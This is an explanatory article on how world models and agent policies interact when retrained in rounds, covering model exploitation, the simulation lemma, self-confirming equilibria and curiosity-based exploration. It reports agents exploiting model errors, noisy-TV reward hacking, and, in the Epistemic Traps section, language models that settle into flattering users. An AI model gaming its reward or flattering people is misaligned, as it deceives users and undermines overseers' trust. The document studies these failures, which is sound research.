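# Feedback loops between agent data collection and world model retraining

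## The loop between agent, data and world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows an action and can stand in for the real environment while an agent trains. The environment may be a video game, a robot's workbench, a website or a public road. At each step the world model takes the current state (a description of the situation, such as a camera frame or a list of joint angles) and an action, and predicts the next state, often together with a reward, the number that scores how well the step went. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes video generators whose predicted futures merely look plausible. It requires the predicted future to change in the right way when the robot's action changes. This restriction makes sense for any agent that trains inside the model, because the agent learns from the difference its actions make.

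The agent's policy is the rule or network that chooses its actions. When the policy acts in the real environment, each step yields a real transition, which is a record of the state, the action and the next state. When the policy acts in the world model, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, and the resulting sequence is an imagined rollout. Some researchers call this dreaming.

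Imagined rollouts are cheap. Real transitions cost time and wear out hardware, and in some settings they put people at risk. The saving can be large. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, and after 300,000 real steps their agent performed as well as a strong method without a world model did after 3 million. (The "real" environment in that experiment was itself a physics simulator, as it is in much of this literature.)

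In the loop, the real data arrive in rounds. One round runs as follows:

1. The policy acts in the real environment for a set number of steps.
2. The resulting real transitions join a dataset, which usually still holds those of earlier rounds.
3. An optimiser refits the world model to the dataset, adjusting its parameters so that it gives high probability to the next states on record.
4. The policy trains on imagined rollouts from the refitted model.
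5. The updated policy returns to the real environment, and its transitions are the data of the next round.

Janner and colleagues' method follows this outline, except that each imagined rollout begins at a state drawn from the real dataset instead of at the start of the task. The rollouts run for only a few steps, which limits how far the model's predictions can drift.

### Origins

The alternation is older than deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a class of architectures that run trial-and-error learning and planning as a single process, operating alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. He demonstrated it on a navigation task in which the agent planned routes with the model while still learning it. His 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning,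 and Reacting*, already allowed for world models that are "ofttimes incorrect". Janner and colleagues point out that Dyna is a special case of their own scheme in which imagined rollouts are one step long.

Sutton's papers already used the term "world model", but much of the current interest dates from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls their paper an explicit homage to an architecture Schmidhuber published in 1990, and credits it with making the approach work at scale on raw pixels. In one of Ha and Schmidhuber's tasks, based on the video game Doom, the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. The task counts as solved if average survival exceeds 750 steps. They recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy, then trained one network on the recordings to compress each frame into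 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small policy, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the predictor. In the actual game, this policy survived about 1,100 steps on average.

That experiment did not need a loop because a single batch of data from a random policy was enough to train the model. Ha and Schmidhuber recognized that this would not work in harder environments, where an agent can reach some parts of the world only after it has learned to act well. A random player, for example, never reaches the second level of a game. For such cases they proposed an iterative procedure that starts with random parameters for the model and policy. It runs the policy in the actual environment, stores every action and observation, trains the model on this data, and then trains the policy inside the model. If the task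 is still unsolved, the procedure returns to the environment to collect more data. They did not test it because their own tasks did not require it.

### Training once and training in rounds

When a world model is trained once on a fixed dataset, coverage (how much of the space of states and actions the real data include) is settled before training begins. The dataset limits what the model can learn, and what the policy learns in the model doesn't change the dataset. In a loop, the policy trained in the model determines what data are collected next, so each model affects the data used to train its successor. For example, a delivery robot whose policy always takes the left-hand corridor records thousands of transitions there and none in the right-hand one. Retraining then improves the model's predictions for the left corridor, while its predictions for the right remain guesses.

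A world model's error depends on which states and actions it is measured over. Standard training minimises average error over the dataset, which reflects the policy that collected it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this average with the maximum error over all states and actions, which appears in textbook guarantees but is hard to measure. A model may have a low average error on the old policy's data but a high one on the states the new policy visits.

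Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error on each successive version. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. It rose more slowly when the original dataset was larger, so a model with more data also generalised better to nearby policies. The finding supports reusing a model for a while, but it also explains why the agent must eventually collect new data and retrain the model.

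### Model exploitation

Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well in the world model, which can include behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. This is called model exploitation. Suppose a world model is right about 999 states in 1,000 but wrongly predicts an enormous reward at the remaining one. Its average error across all states may look negligible, but a policy that maximises predicted return will head for the faulty state whenever it can, so the error is huge on the states it visits.

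Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem in the Doom task. In early experiments, their agent found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing in some rollouts and made fireballs vanish as they formed. No movement has these effects in the actual game. They raised the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction, so that a trick depending on one precise prediction would stop working reliably. The scores below are average survival times over 100 games, inside the model and in the actual game.

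| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | n/a | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was nearly perfect in the model and slightly worse than random in the game. Part of that gap did not come from clever manoeuvres by the agent. With so little randomness, the model never produced a fireball, whatever the agent did, so any policy would have scored well in it. Whether the agent exploits the model or the model leaves out the fireballs, the result is a high score in the model, and only real transitions can reveal that the score is worthless.

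How often agents exploit a model's errors depends on how the model is used. On a simulated hopping task, Janner and colleagues found that a trained policy's returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated, with no sign of exploitation. They attribute this to short rollouts. On the same task, rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate but trained the policy less well than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

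Long rollouts can go wrong even when the policy is not exploiting the model, because a model that predicts well from real frames may predict badly from its own. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tests this in 512-step sessions where agents return to rooms they have already visited and the model has to predict the room from the stored history. Two of the designs tested limit how far back their lower layers look. These models could use the history when it held true frames, but lost almost all of that ability when it held their own predicted frames. A benchmark that feeds the model real frames at every step would have missed the problem.

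### The simulation lemma

A standard result in reinforcement learning bounds how far a policy's score in the model can differ from its score in reality. Stating it requires two definitions.

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A policy's return is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. If no reward exceeds 1, the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, often called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100.

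Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or equivalently the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a door opens 90% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the distance is 0.2.

In words, the simulation lemma runs: the gap between a policy's return in the model and in reality is at most the model's expected error on the states and actions the policy visits, times a factor that grows with the horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a known reward function,

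$$\left| J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi) \right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat{P}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its return in the world model, $P$ and $\hat{P}$ the real and modelled distributions of the next state, and $d^{\pi}$ the distribution of states and actions the policy visits, with later steps weighted less.

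*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the bound by writing the gap as a discounted sum of one-step errors. At each step, the total variation distance is the amount of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. Landing in a wrong state can change the future return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so one step contributes at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies this by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is why the horizon appears squared in the bound. An error in the predicted reward is multiplied by only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because it does not change which state the agent reaches next.

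The states in the formula can be those the policy visits in reality, as in that proof, or those it visits in the model, as in the version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023), which has a constant twice as large. Swapping the two environments in the argument turns one version into the other. The version with real states is the useful one for a loop, because each new round of data contains exactly the transitions needed to check the model for the policy that collected them. When the policy changes, $d^{\pi}$ changes too, so the check no longer applies to the current policy.

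At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 9,900, so an average distance of 0.01 permits a gap of 99 on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic bound, which assumes a cap on the error at every state, is too pessimistic. Its proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, so the total misplaced probability can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and modelled distributions still overlap after each step, and with an error of 0.01 at every state their bound is about 50. This bound cannot be improved without more assumptions. In their worst case, the real environment keeps the agent in a rewarding state forever, while the model gives it a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward. A 1% chance per step roughly halves the predicted return.

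Total variation also does not measure how far a wrong prediction is from the truth. In a deterministic environment, if a model places a robot arm one millimetre from its true position, the predicted and true outcomes do not overlap and the distance is 1, the same as if it had placed the arm in the wrong room. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the result for deterministic environments that avoids this problem by assuming that nearby states and actions lead to nearby outcomes, and that small deviations grow no faster than discounting shrinks them. Contact between a hand and an object easily breaks these assumptions.

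The lemma compares one policy in two environments. The loop's purpose is a good policy, and here the relevant quantity is regret, the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy in question. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat{\pi}$ the best in the model. Since $\hat{\pi}$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ inside the model, Lobel and Parr's short argument gives

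$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \left|J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\right| + \left|J(\hat{\pi}) - \hat{J}(\hat{\pi})\right|$$

and the lemma then applies to each term. The term for $\hat{\pi}$ concerns states that the loop does visit. If the model is too optimistic about some region, the policy goes there, fails, and brings back the transitions that correct the model. The term for $\pi^*$ concerns states that the best policy would visit, and nothing in the loop guarantees that any round ever collects data there. A model that is too pessimistic about the right-hand corridor keeps the robot out of it, and the error survives every refit.

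The designer of a loop has to decide how much real experience to collect in places that the current model rates as poor, and which of those places to visit. Refitting the model involves deciding how to weigh old data against new, which errors to penalise most, and whether to train on the model's own rollouts. Training on rollouts raises the worry of model collapse, the degradation of generative models trained over generations on their own output. Over many rounds, models and policies may settle down, or they may keep changing in response to each other. A loop that settles may still be wrong, in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, where the actions are best given the model and the data they produce never contradict it.

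## How a loop can settle on a wrong model

Economists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. A government or firm also acts on a model of its surroundings, sees only the results of its own actions, and re-estimates the model from those results. Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993, independently described how this kind of learning can settle on a wrong model. This state is now usually called a self-confirming equilibrium, Fudenberg and Levine's term.

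### Self-confirming equilibrium in a loop

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines a self-confirming equilibrium of a game as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct at every point that play reaches. Nash equilibrium requires beliefs to be correct at the unreached points too. Players in a self-confirming equilibrium can therefore hold false beliefs, but only about points that play never reaches.

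In the loop, the environment takes the place of the other players and the world model takes the place of the beliefs. A policy $\pi$ and a world model $\hat{P}$ are in a self-confirming equilibrium if

$$\hat{J}(\pi) \ge \hat{J}(\pi') \ \text{ for every policy } \pi', \qquad \hat{P}(\cdot\mid s,a) = P(\cdot\mid s,a) \ \text{ wherever } d^{\pi}(s,a) > 0.$$

A loop can stop changing when its policy is optimal in the world model and the model is right about every state and action the policy visits. The model can still be wrong about the others. Another round of data collection adds only transitions the model already predicts, so retraining changes neither the model nor the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this situation a rest point and warns that the policy there may be suboptimal when the model class does not contain the true model. The policy may also be suboptimal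 when the class does contain it, because the collected data may not be enough to identify the true model.

The usual check for a bad model fails here. By the simulation lemma, zero error on the visited states means that the policy's return in the model equals its return in reality, so comparing the two scores shows no gap. The error shows up only in regret. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, split regret exactly, keeping the signs that Lobel and Parr's bound drops:

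$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat{J}(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\hat{\pi})\big] + \big[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive. The last bracket is the amount by which the model overestimates the value of $\hat{\pi}$, the best policy in the model, and it is zero at a self-confirming equilibrium. Any regret there must come from the first bracket, which is positive when the model underestimates the value of the truly best policy. Voloshin and colleagues derived the split for learning from a fixed dataset, but it is an identity, so it also holds in a loop.

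Fudenberg and Levine also distinguish populations in which agents in the same role hold different beliefs. Similarly, ten robots that each train on their own recordings can settle on ten different wrong models. If they pool their data and share a model, that model has to fit what all ten have seen.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which always gives a reward of 1, or route B, which gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. B's average reward is 1.6, so the robot should always take it. The robot knows A's reward but has to estimate B's success rate. It starts from a uniform prior, treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its estimate is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$.

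If the first try of B fails, the estimated chance that B succeeds is 1/3 and the predicted value of B is 0.67. A greedy robot, which always takes the route with the higher predicted value, then takes A forever. The model's prediction error stays at zero because A always gives the predicted reward, but the robot gets 0.6 less reward per episode, on average, than it would on B.

If the robot starts on B and stays on its current route whenever the two look equally good, the formula makes it abandon B as soon as failures outnumber successes. When B succeeds 80% of the time, this eventually happens in a quarter of all runs, including the fifth of runs in which the first try fails.

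The robot can escape by trying B at random. After one failure and one success, its estimate of B's success rate is 1/2 and B's estimated value is exactly 1, the same as A's, so it stays on A. A second success raises the estimate to 3/5 and the value to 1.2, and the robot switches. If it takes B at random in 5% of episodes, two tries take 40 episodes on average. Both succeed only 64% of the time, and the average wait is about 67 episodes when it includes making up for further failures. Under the model's estimates, the first random try is worth 0.33 less than A, and the next one, after a success, is worth the same as A. Each try actually gains 0.6 over A on average.

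### Why pessimistic errors last

Now suppose B succeeds only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.6 and A is the better route, but the robot's first try of B succeeds. The estimated success rate rises to 2/3 and the predicted value to 1.33, so the greedy robot keeps taking B. Most of these trips fail, which lowers the estimate, and after five more trips on average the robot gives up on B. This optimistic error reduces its total reward by 2 on average, whereas the pessimistic error in the original example reduces it by 0.6 in every episode indefinitely.

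As with the right-hand corridor earlier, the pessimistic error keeps the robot away from the data that would correct it. Fudenberg and Levine draw the same contrast in economic policy, between errors that are discovered and errors that persist. Their first example illustrates the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relation estimated under one policy may break down when the policy changes. A ruler takes a quarter of the peasants' corn in peacetime and all of it in wartime. An econometrician observes that high taxes bring in four times as much revenue and recommends making them permanent. The peasants then eat their seed instead of planting it, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake. In the opposite case, a central bank wrongly believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, so it keeps inflation high and never sees the data that would prove it wrong.

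They also used simulations with two options to measure how much each type of error lowers the agent's performance. One option is known to give a reward of 0. The other is new and gives +1 or −1, and the agent starts with the wrong belief about whether its average reward is positive or negative. The agent is a rational Bayesian that discounts future rewards and takes account of what it may learn from a trial. The score in the table is the discounted share of time the agent spends on the better option, averaged over 10,000 runs. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as if it had known from the start which option was better.

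| True average payoff (size) | Believed payoff (size) | Discount factor | Belief too optimistic | Belief too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.965 |

The impatient agents never recover from a pessimistic belief. More patient agents sometimes do better with a pessimistic belief than with an optimistic one, because in the pessimistic case the new option is the better one, so each test of it increases their reward on average. But if the initial belief is bad enough, even a patient agent never tries the new option.

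This result should not reassure designers of loops, even though they often set discount factors of 0.99. Fudenberg and Levine's patient agent plans ahead over its own future beliefs, so it knows that a trial today could improve its later choices. A policy that trains in a fixed world model has no incentive to run such trials, because nothing it does in an imagined rollout improves the model. It may be patient about rewards, but it puts no value on information, so it resembles the impatient agents in the table. Exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting places where the model is uncertain, are meant to supply that missing value.

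Small random variations in actions help in some environments. If payoffs change smoothly with the action, Fudenberg and Levine expect gradual adjustment, such as a firm repeatedly trying slightly different prices, to lead at least to a local maximum. The same should hold for noise added to a robot's motor commands, but that noise won't help the robot discover a route at the other end of the building.

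Experiments can even strengthen a wrong belief. In another of their examples, two countries compete for two units of foreign investment and normally grant the investor a monopoly. In 10% of periods, one country refuses, but never both, and the investor moves everything to the other. An analyst looking at each country's data separately finds that refusing a monopoly yields zero welfare, while granting one yields 3.3 on average. If both countries refused, the investor would stay and each country's welfare would be 4. The data are accurate, but the trials never change both countries' policies at once. A robot could make the same mistake if it tested a new grasp only with its old approach angle, when the grasp works only with a new angle.

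### Penalties for uncertainty

Many methods that train a policy in a learned model guard against model exploitation by reducing the reward where the model is uncertain. MOPO (2020) subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward, in proportion to the model's estimated error at that state and action. MOReL (2020) trains several models on the same data and measures ensemble disagreement, the spread of their predictions. If the spread exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout ends with a large negative reward.

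Both methods were designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed dataset and collects no more data. Pessimism makes sense there because no later round will correct an optimistic error. In the regret identity, the penalty shrinks the last bracket (the overrating of the chosen policy) but may enlarge the first (the underrating of the best policy). In a loop, new data would correct the overrating even without the penalty, but the loop can't correct the underrating that the penalty adds.

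In the two-route example, suppose the robot applies a penalty to B's predicted value, subtracting one standard deviation of its uncertainty about that value. Before any trial, this lowers B's value from 1 to 0.42, so the robot never takes B. All greedy robots then get stuck on A, compared with a quarter of them without the penalty.

Random tries still help, but they take longer. If B has failed once, its value with the penalty is 0.20, and two successes raise it only to 0.80. The robot needs four successes in a row to prefer B. With random tries in 5% of episodes, that takes 80 episodes on average, even if no try fails. The penalty on a route shrinks only as the robot collects data on it, so an unused route keeps its full penalty.

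A loop can still use a penalty where a failed trial might break a machine or injure someone. One option is to keep the penalty in the policy that performs the task and collect data with another policy that lacks it. If the same penalised policy both performs the task and collects the data, it will avoid the places where new data would improve the model most.

### When the model class excludes the truth

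In the two-route example, more data on B would solve the problem. More data may not help if the model is misspecified, meaning that its class does not contain the true environment. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the equilibrium concept to this case. The policy must still be optimal given the model, but the model only has to be the best fit in its class to the data the policy produces, even if it is wrong about what the policy visits.

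They measure fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. Written for the loop, a model with parameters $\theta$ is a best fit if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\hat{P}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

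The standard refit chooses the model that makes the recorded next states most probable. With enough data, this minimises the same average. That average depends on $d^{\pi}$, so the best fit changes when the policy changes.

The first half of the name comes from the statistician Berk, who showed in 1966 what happens to beliefs when none of the models a learner considers is right. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates his result with a fair coin. If the learner considers only heads probabilities of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, its beliefs settle on 0.6, the closest fit. The weight on the other values shrinks exponentially with the number of flips, so the learner becomes more and more certain of a false value. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, its beliefs swing between the two forever.

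Esponda and Pouzo (2016) note that when an agent chooses the data it learns from, its beliefs can stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting. Suppose a robot can cross a floor at speed 0 (slow), 1 (medium) or 2 (fast). A slow crossing earns a reward of 1, a medium one earns 0 because the wheels shake the load off at that speed, and a fast one earns 1.4. The world model predicts reward as a linear function of speed, and each refit minimises the squared error over all crossings. The robot goes slowly 90% of the time and tries each of the other speeds 5% of the time.

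The best-fitting line predicts 0.97 for slow, 0.95 for medium and 0.93 for fast, so the robot stays slow. Even if it records a million fast crossings, each with a reward of 1.4, the refit still predicts 0.93 for fast as long as the proportions of the three speeds stay the same. If the robot instead starts out fast and goes fast 90% of the time, the line predicts 0.53 for slow and 1.37 for fast, and the robot stays fast. Both outcomes are stable under the same exploration, so the starting point determines which one the loop settles on. A model with a separate estimate for each speed would find the correct answer after a few tries.

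When a model is wrong because data are missing, its predictions still match everything the agent currently sees, so the error doesn't show up in the data. If the model is misspecified and the agent keeps experimenting, some errors persist however often the model is refitted, like the gap between 0.93 and 1.4. These errors are easy to miss in an average, because the line is off by less than 0.03 in the slow 90% of crossings.

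How often this happens to neural world models is an open question. A large network can represent far more than a straight line. But even a large model cannot represent an effect that depends on what happened a minute earlier if it receives only the current camera frame. A model that compresses each frame into a few numbers may also lose a detail that matters later.

Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem is that if the behaviour of agents who learn in this way converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee convergence. Their setting is also simpler than most loops, because the same decision recurs in every period and an action does not change the next period's state. The 2026 review lists Markov decision processes, in which actions do change later states, among the related settings it leaves aside. The formula above extends the idea to such environments, but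 the 2016 theorem does not automatically apply to them.

An agent might also suspect that all its models are wrong and choose its actions cautiously. Formenti's (2026) master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies such players in large populations. He proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibrium actions. For a loop, this suggests recording as much as possible about each step, since a full record can rule out wrong models that the score alone would not. He also shows that, in general, greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect on the set of equilibria. The penalty may therefore not always do the harm it did on the two routes. It did harm there because the robot knew one route perfectly and the other hardly at all, though a loop that keeps repeating the same behaviour tends to create that situation.

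### Evidence from experiments

*Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest experimental case, a simulated search for a good material or design. The search space has five dimensions, and the true score of every point is known. It contains a broad, easily found region A, where scores peak at about 0.7, and a narrow, remote region B, where they peak at 1.0. The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next points by how much improvement they might bring. Each run began with 32 points and added 10 in each of 30 rounds, for 332 in all.

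In 19 of 20 runs, the final model still ranked A above B and the search had found nothing better than A. The researchers excluded the remaining run, which found a third region with a peak of 0.9. They then added a few accurate new observations to each of the 19 histories and refitted the model. The table shows the number of runs in which the refitted model ranked B first.

| New observations | Random points | Points near B | Starting at B's centre |
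|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same histories in a world where A really was better, and none of the additions made the model switch to B. So five observations in the right place corrected the model, while ten random ones did not. The random ones probably failed because the space is so large. In five dimensions, a random point has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in a region that spans a tenth of each axis. Making 5% of tries random was enough for the robot with two routes, but it would help very little here.

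Zhang and colleagues made B hard to find and kept only runs that had gone wrong, so 19 of 19 is not an estimate of how often loops fail. They also knew which two regions to compare, and a real designer who knew that would not need the test. Correcting the ranking did not improve the model's accuracy across the whole space to the same extent.

The experiment contains the essential loop, in which a model is used to choose the data for its own retraining. But it isn't a world model in the full sense, because it predicts a single score for each point and doesn't model a sequence of states. The problem would probably be worse in an environment with many steps, where the agent may have to learn a long chain of actions before it can reach the neglected region.

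Other experiments in the same paper are less relevant to the loop because the researchers put the error into the learning signal themselves, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium every recorded transition is accurate. They trained a simulated hopping robot without a world model and subtracted 1 from every reward. True returns fell by 30% to 42% with no obvious breakdown in training, so a run can look normal while performance declines. The researchers say they did not establish strict convergence in these runs. Their one theorem proves that gradient descent with a lasting bias can converge to the wrong point, under convexity conditions that neural networks don't meet.

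Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply Esponda and Pouzo's framework to language models. The action is a response, the consequence is the feedback it receives, and the "world model" is a set of hypotheses about how responses lead to feedback. Suppose a language model's hypotheses cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Flattering answers earn approval, the approval supports the hypothesis that users want flattery, and the model keeps flattering. Xu, Qu and colleagues argue that some reward settings produce a stable habit of this kind, while others produce an endless cycle between behaviours.

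Their framework also covers learners that never settle. Its procedure starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that would not be optimal under any model that best fits data from the remaining actions. They use Esponda and Pouzo's theorem that any action the learner keeps taking in the long run must be among those left at the end. If a loop has few possible policies, a designer could in principle use this procedure to list the ones that retraining might end in. The theorem assumes a Bayesian learner whose actions become optimal for its beliefs, and a neural network trained for a limited number of steps meets that condition only approximately.

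Xu and colleagues tested six families of language models and report that the models' behaviour matched the predicted boundaries between safe and unsafe conduct. This supports the framework as a description of how these models respond to rewards, but it doesn't show that they contain world models of the assumed form. The experiments are only an analogy for agents that train in a learned simulator, which are a different kind of system. The framework's definition of a best fit does apply directly to those agents, because the refit in a loop also tries to find the model that best explains data from the agent's own policy.

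## Exploring where the world model can learn most

Random tries got the delivery robot back onto route B, but they rarely reach a small region of a large space. A more directed method rewards the agent for collecting data that will improve the model. The designer adds this intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes from its own predictions, to the task reward or uses it alone. Ideally the reward would equal how much visiting a state improves the model. That improvement is unknown before the visit, and measuring it afterwards takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed several substitutes.

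### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The simplest substitute is the size of the model's error on the step just taken,

$$r = \lVert \hat{s}' - s' \rVert,$$

the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace this reward to a paper that Schmidhuber published in 1991. It is high where the model predicts badly and shrinks as retraining corrects the model. It can work well: in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with no other reward learned to play many Atari games.

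Rewarding prediction error causes problems when part of the environment is random. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows random static. No amount of data makes the next frame predictable, so the agent keeps earning reward by watching the screen and stops exploring the maze. This is the noisy-TV problem. Even a perfect model would not help, because its average error on a random transition equals the randomness of that transition. The 2018 study put such a television in a maze and found that learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes the behaviour as reward hacking, since the policy maximises the reward as written without gaining useful information.

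One early remedy was to measure prediction error only on features of the scene that the agent can affect, which excludes leaves moving in the wind. This fails when the agent has a remote control for a television, because its own button presses change the picture.

The same problem can appear in an environment that isn't random. The 2018 study notes that a poor learning algorithm, a model class that is too limited or a missing observation can have the same effect. In the floor-crossing example, no straight line fits all three speeds, so retraining would only move the error from one speed to another, and a prediction-error reward would never disappear.

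### Information gain

A better reward counts only reducible uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, and ignores randomness in the environment itself. Information gain is the standard way to define it. The agent treats the parameters $\Theta$ of the world model as unknown and holds a probability distribution over them, given the data $\mathcal{D}$ so far. Entropy, written $H$, measures how uncertain a distribution is: 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The information gain of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters once the next state $S'$ is known:

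$$I(S';\Theta \mid s,a,\mathcal{D}) \;=\; H(\Theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[H(\Theta\mid\mathcal{D},s,a,s')\big].$$

This equals the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old distribution over parameters to the new one, so it also measures how far the next transition should move the agent's beliefs. A third form is the most useful in practice:

$$I(S';\Theta \mid s,a,\mathcal{D}) \;=\; H(S'\mid s,a,\mathcal{D}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(S'\mid s,a,\theta)\big].$$

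The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the parameters were known. For the static on the television, the two terms are equal once the model has learned that the screen is random, so the reward is zero.

The exact calculation is out of reach for a large neural network. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated it with a Bayesian neural network, in which each parameter has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. After each real step, their algorithm works out how far an update on the new transition would move this distribution. It adds that distance to the task reward $r$:

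$$r' = r + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{new}}\,\big\|\,q_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $q$ is the distribution over parameters and $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent explores.

The experiments used simulated control tasks that give a reward only for success, such as driving a car out of a valley or swinging a pole upright. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal, and agents with a prediction-error reward also did badly. VIME reached it in most cases, across ten runs per task. If the bonus weight $\eta$ was too large, the agent explored at the expense of the task, and if it was too small, the bonus had no effect. A wide range of values in between worked.

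### Ensemble disagreement

VIME rewards the agent for information it has already gained. The policy therefore learns to return to places that were informative on the last visit, and must unlearn this once they are no longer novel. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) call this over-commitment in *Model-Based Active Exploration*. Their method, MAX, estimates the information gain of a transition before the agent makes it.

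MAX trains several world models, each on a different subset of the data, and treats them as samples from the agent's beliefs. With $N$ models, the third form of information gain becomes the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their entropies:

$$u(s,a) \;\approx\; H\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{P}_i(\cdot\mid s,a)\Big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(\hat{P}_i(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

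If every model predicts that a door opens half the time, both terms are 1 bit and the reward is zero. If half the models are certain that it opens and half are certain that it stays shut, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's prediction has zero entropy, so the reward is 1 bit. The agent can compute this reward from predictions alone, even for states it has never visited. MAX therefore builds an imagined environment in which this disagreement is the reward, trains a policy there, and uses the policy to collect the next real transitions.

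The main test was a chain of 50 states, in which the agent starts near the left end and can move left or right. The two actions are swapped in about half of the states, so always choosing right fails. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two methods that learn without a world model had covered 40% after 60 episodes. Part of this gap arose because those two methods also had to earn reward while they explored, whereas MAX ignored reward. When the researchers made the leftmost state random, MAX slowed down but still explored the chain.

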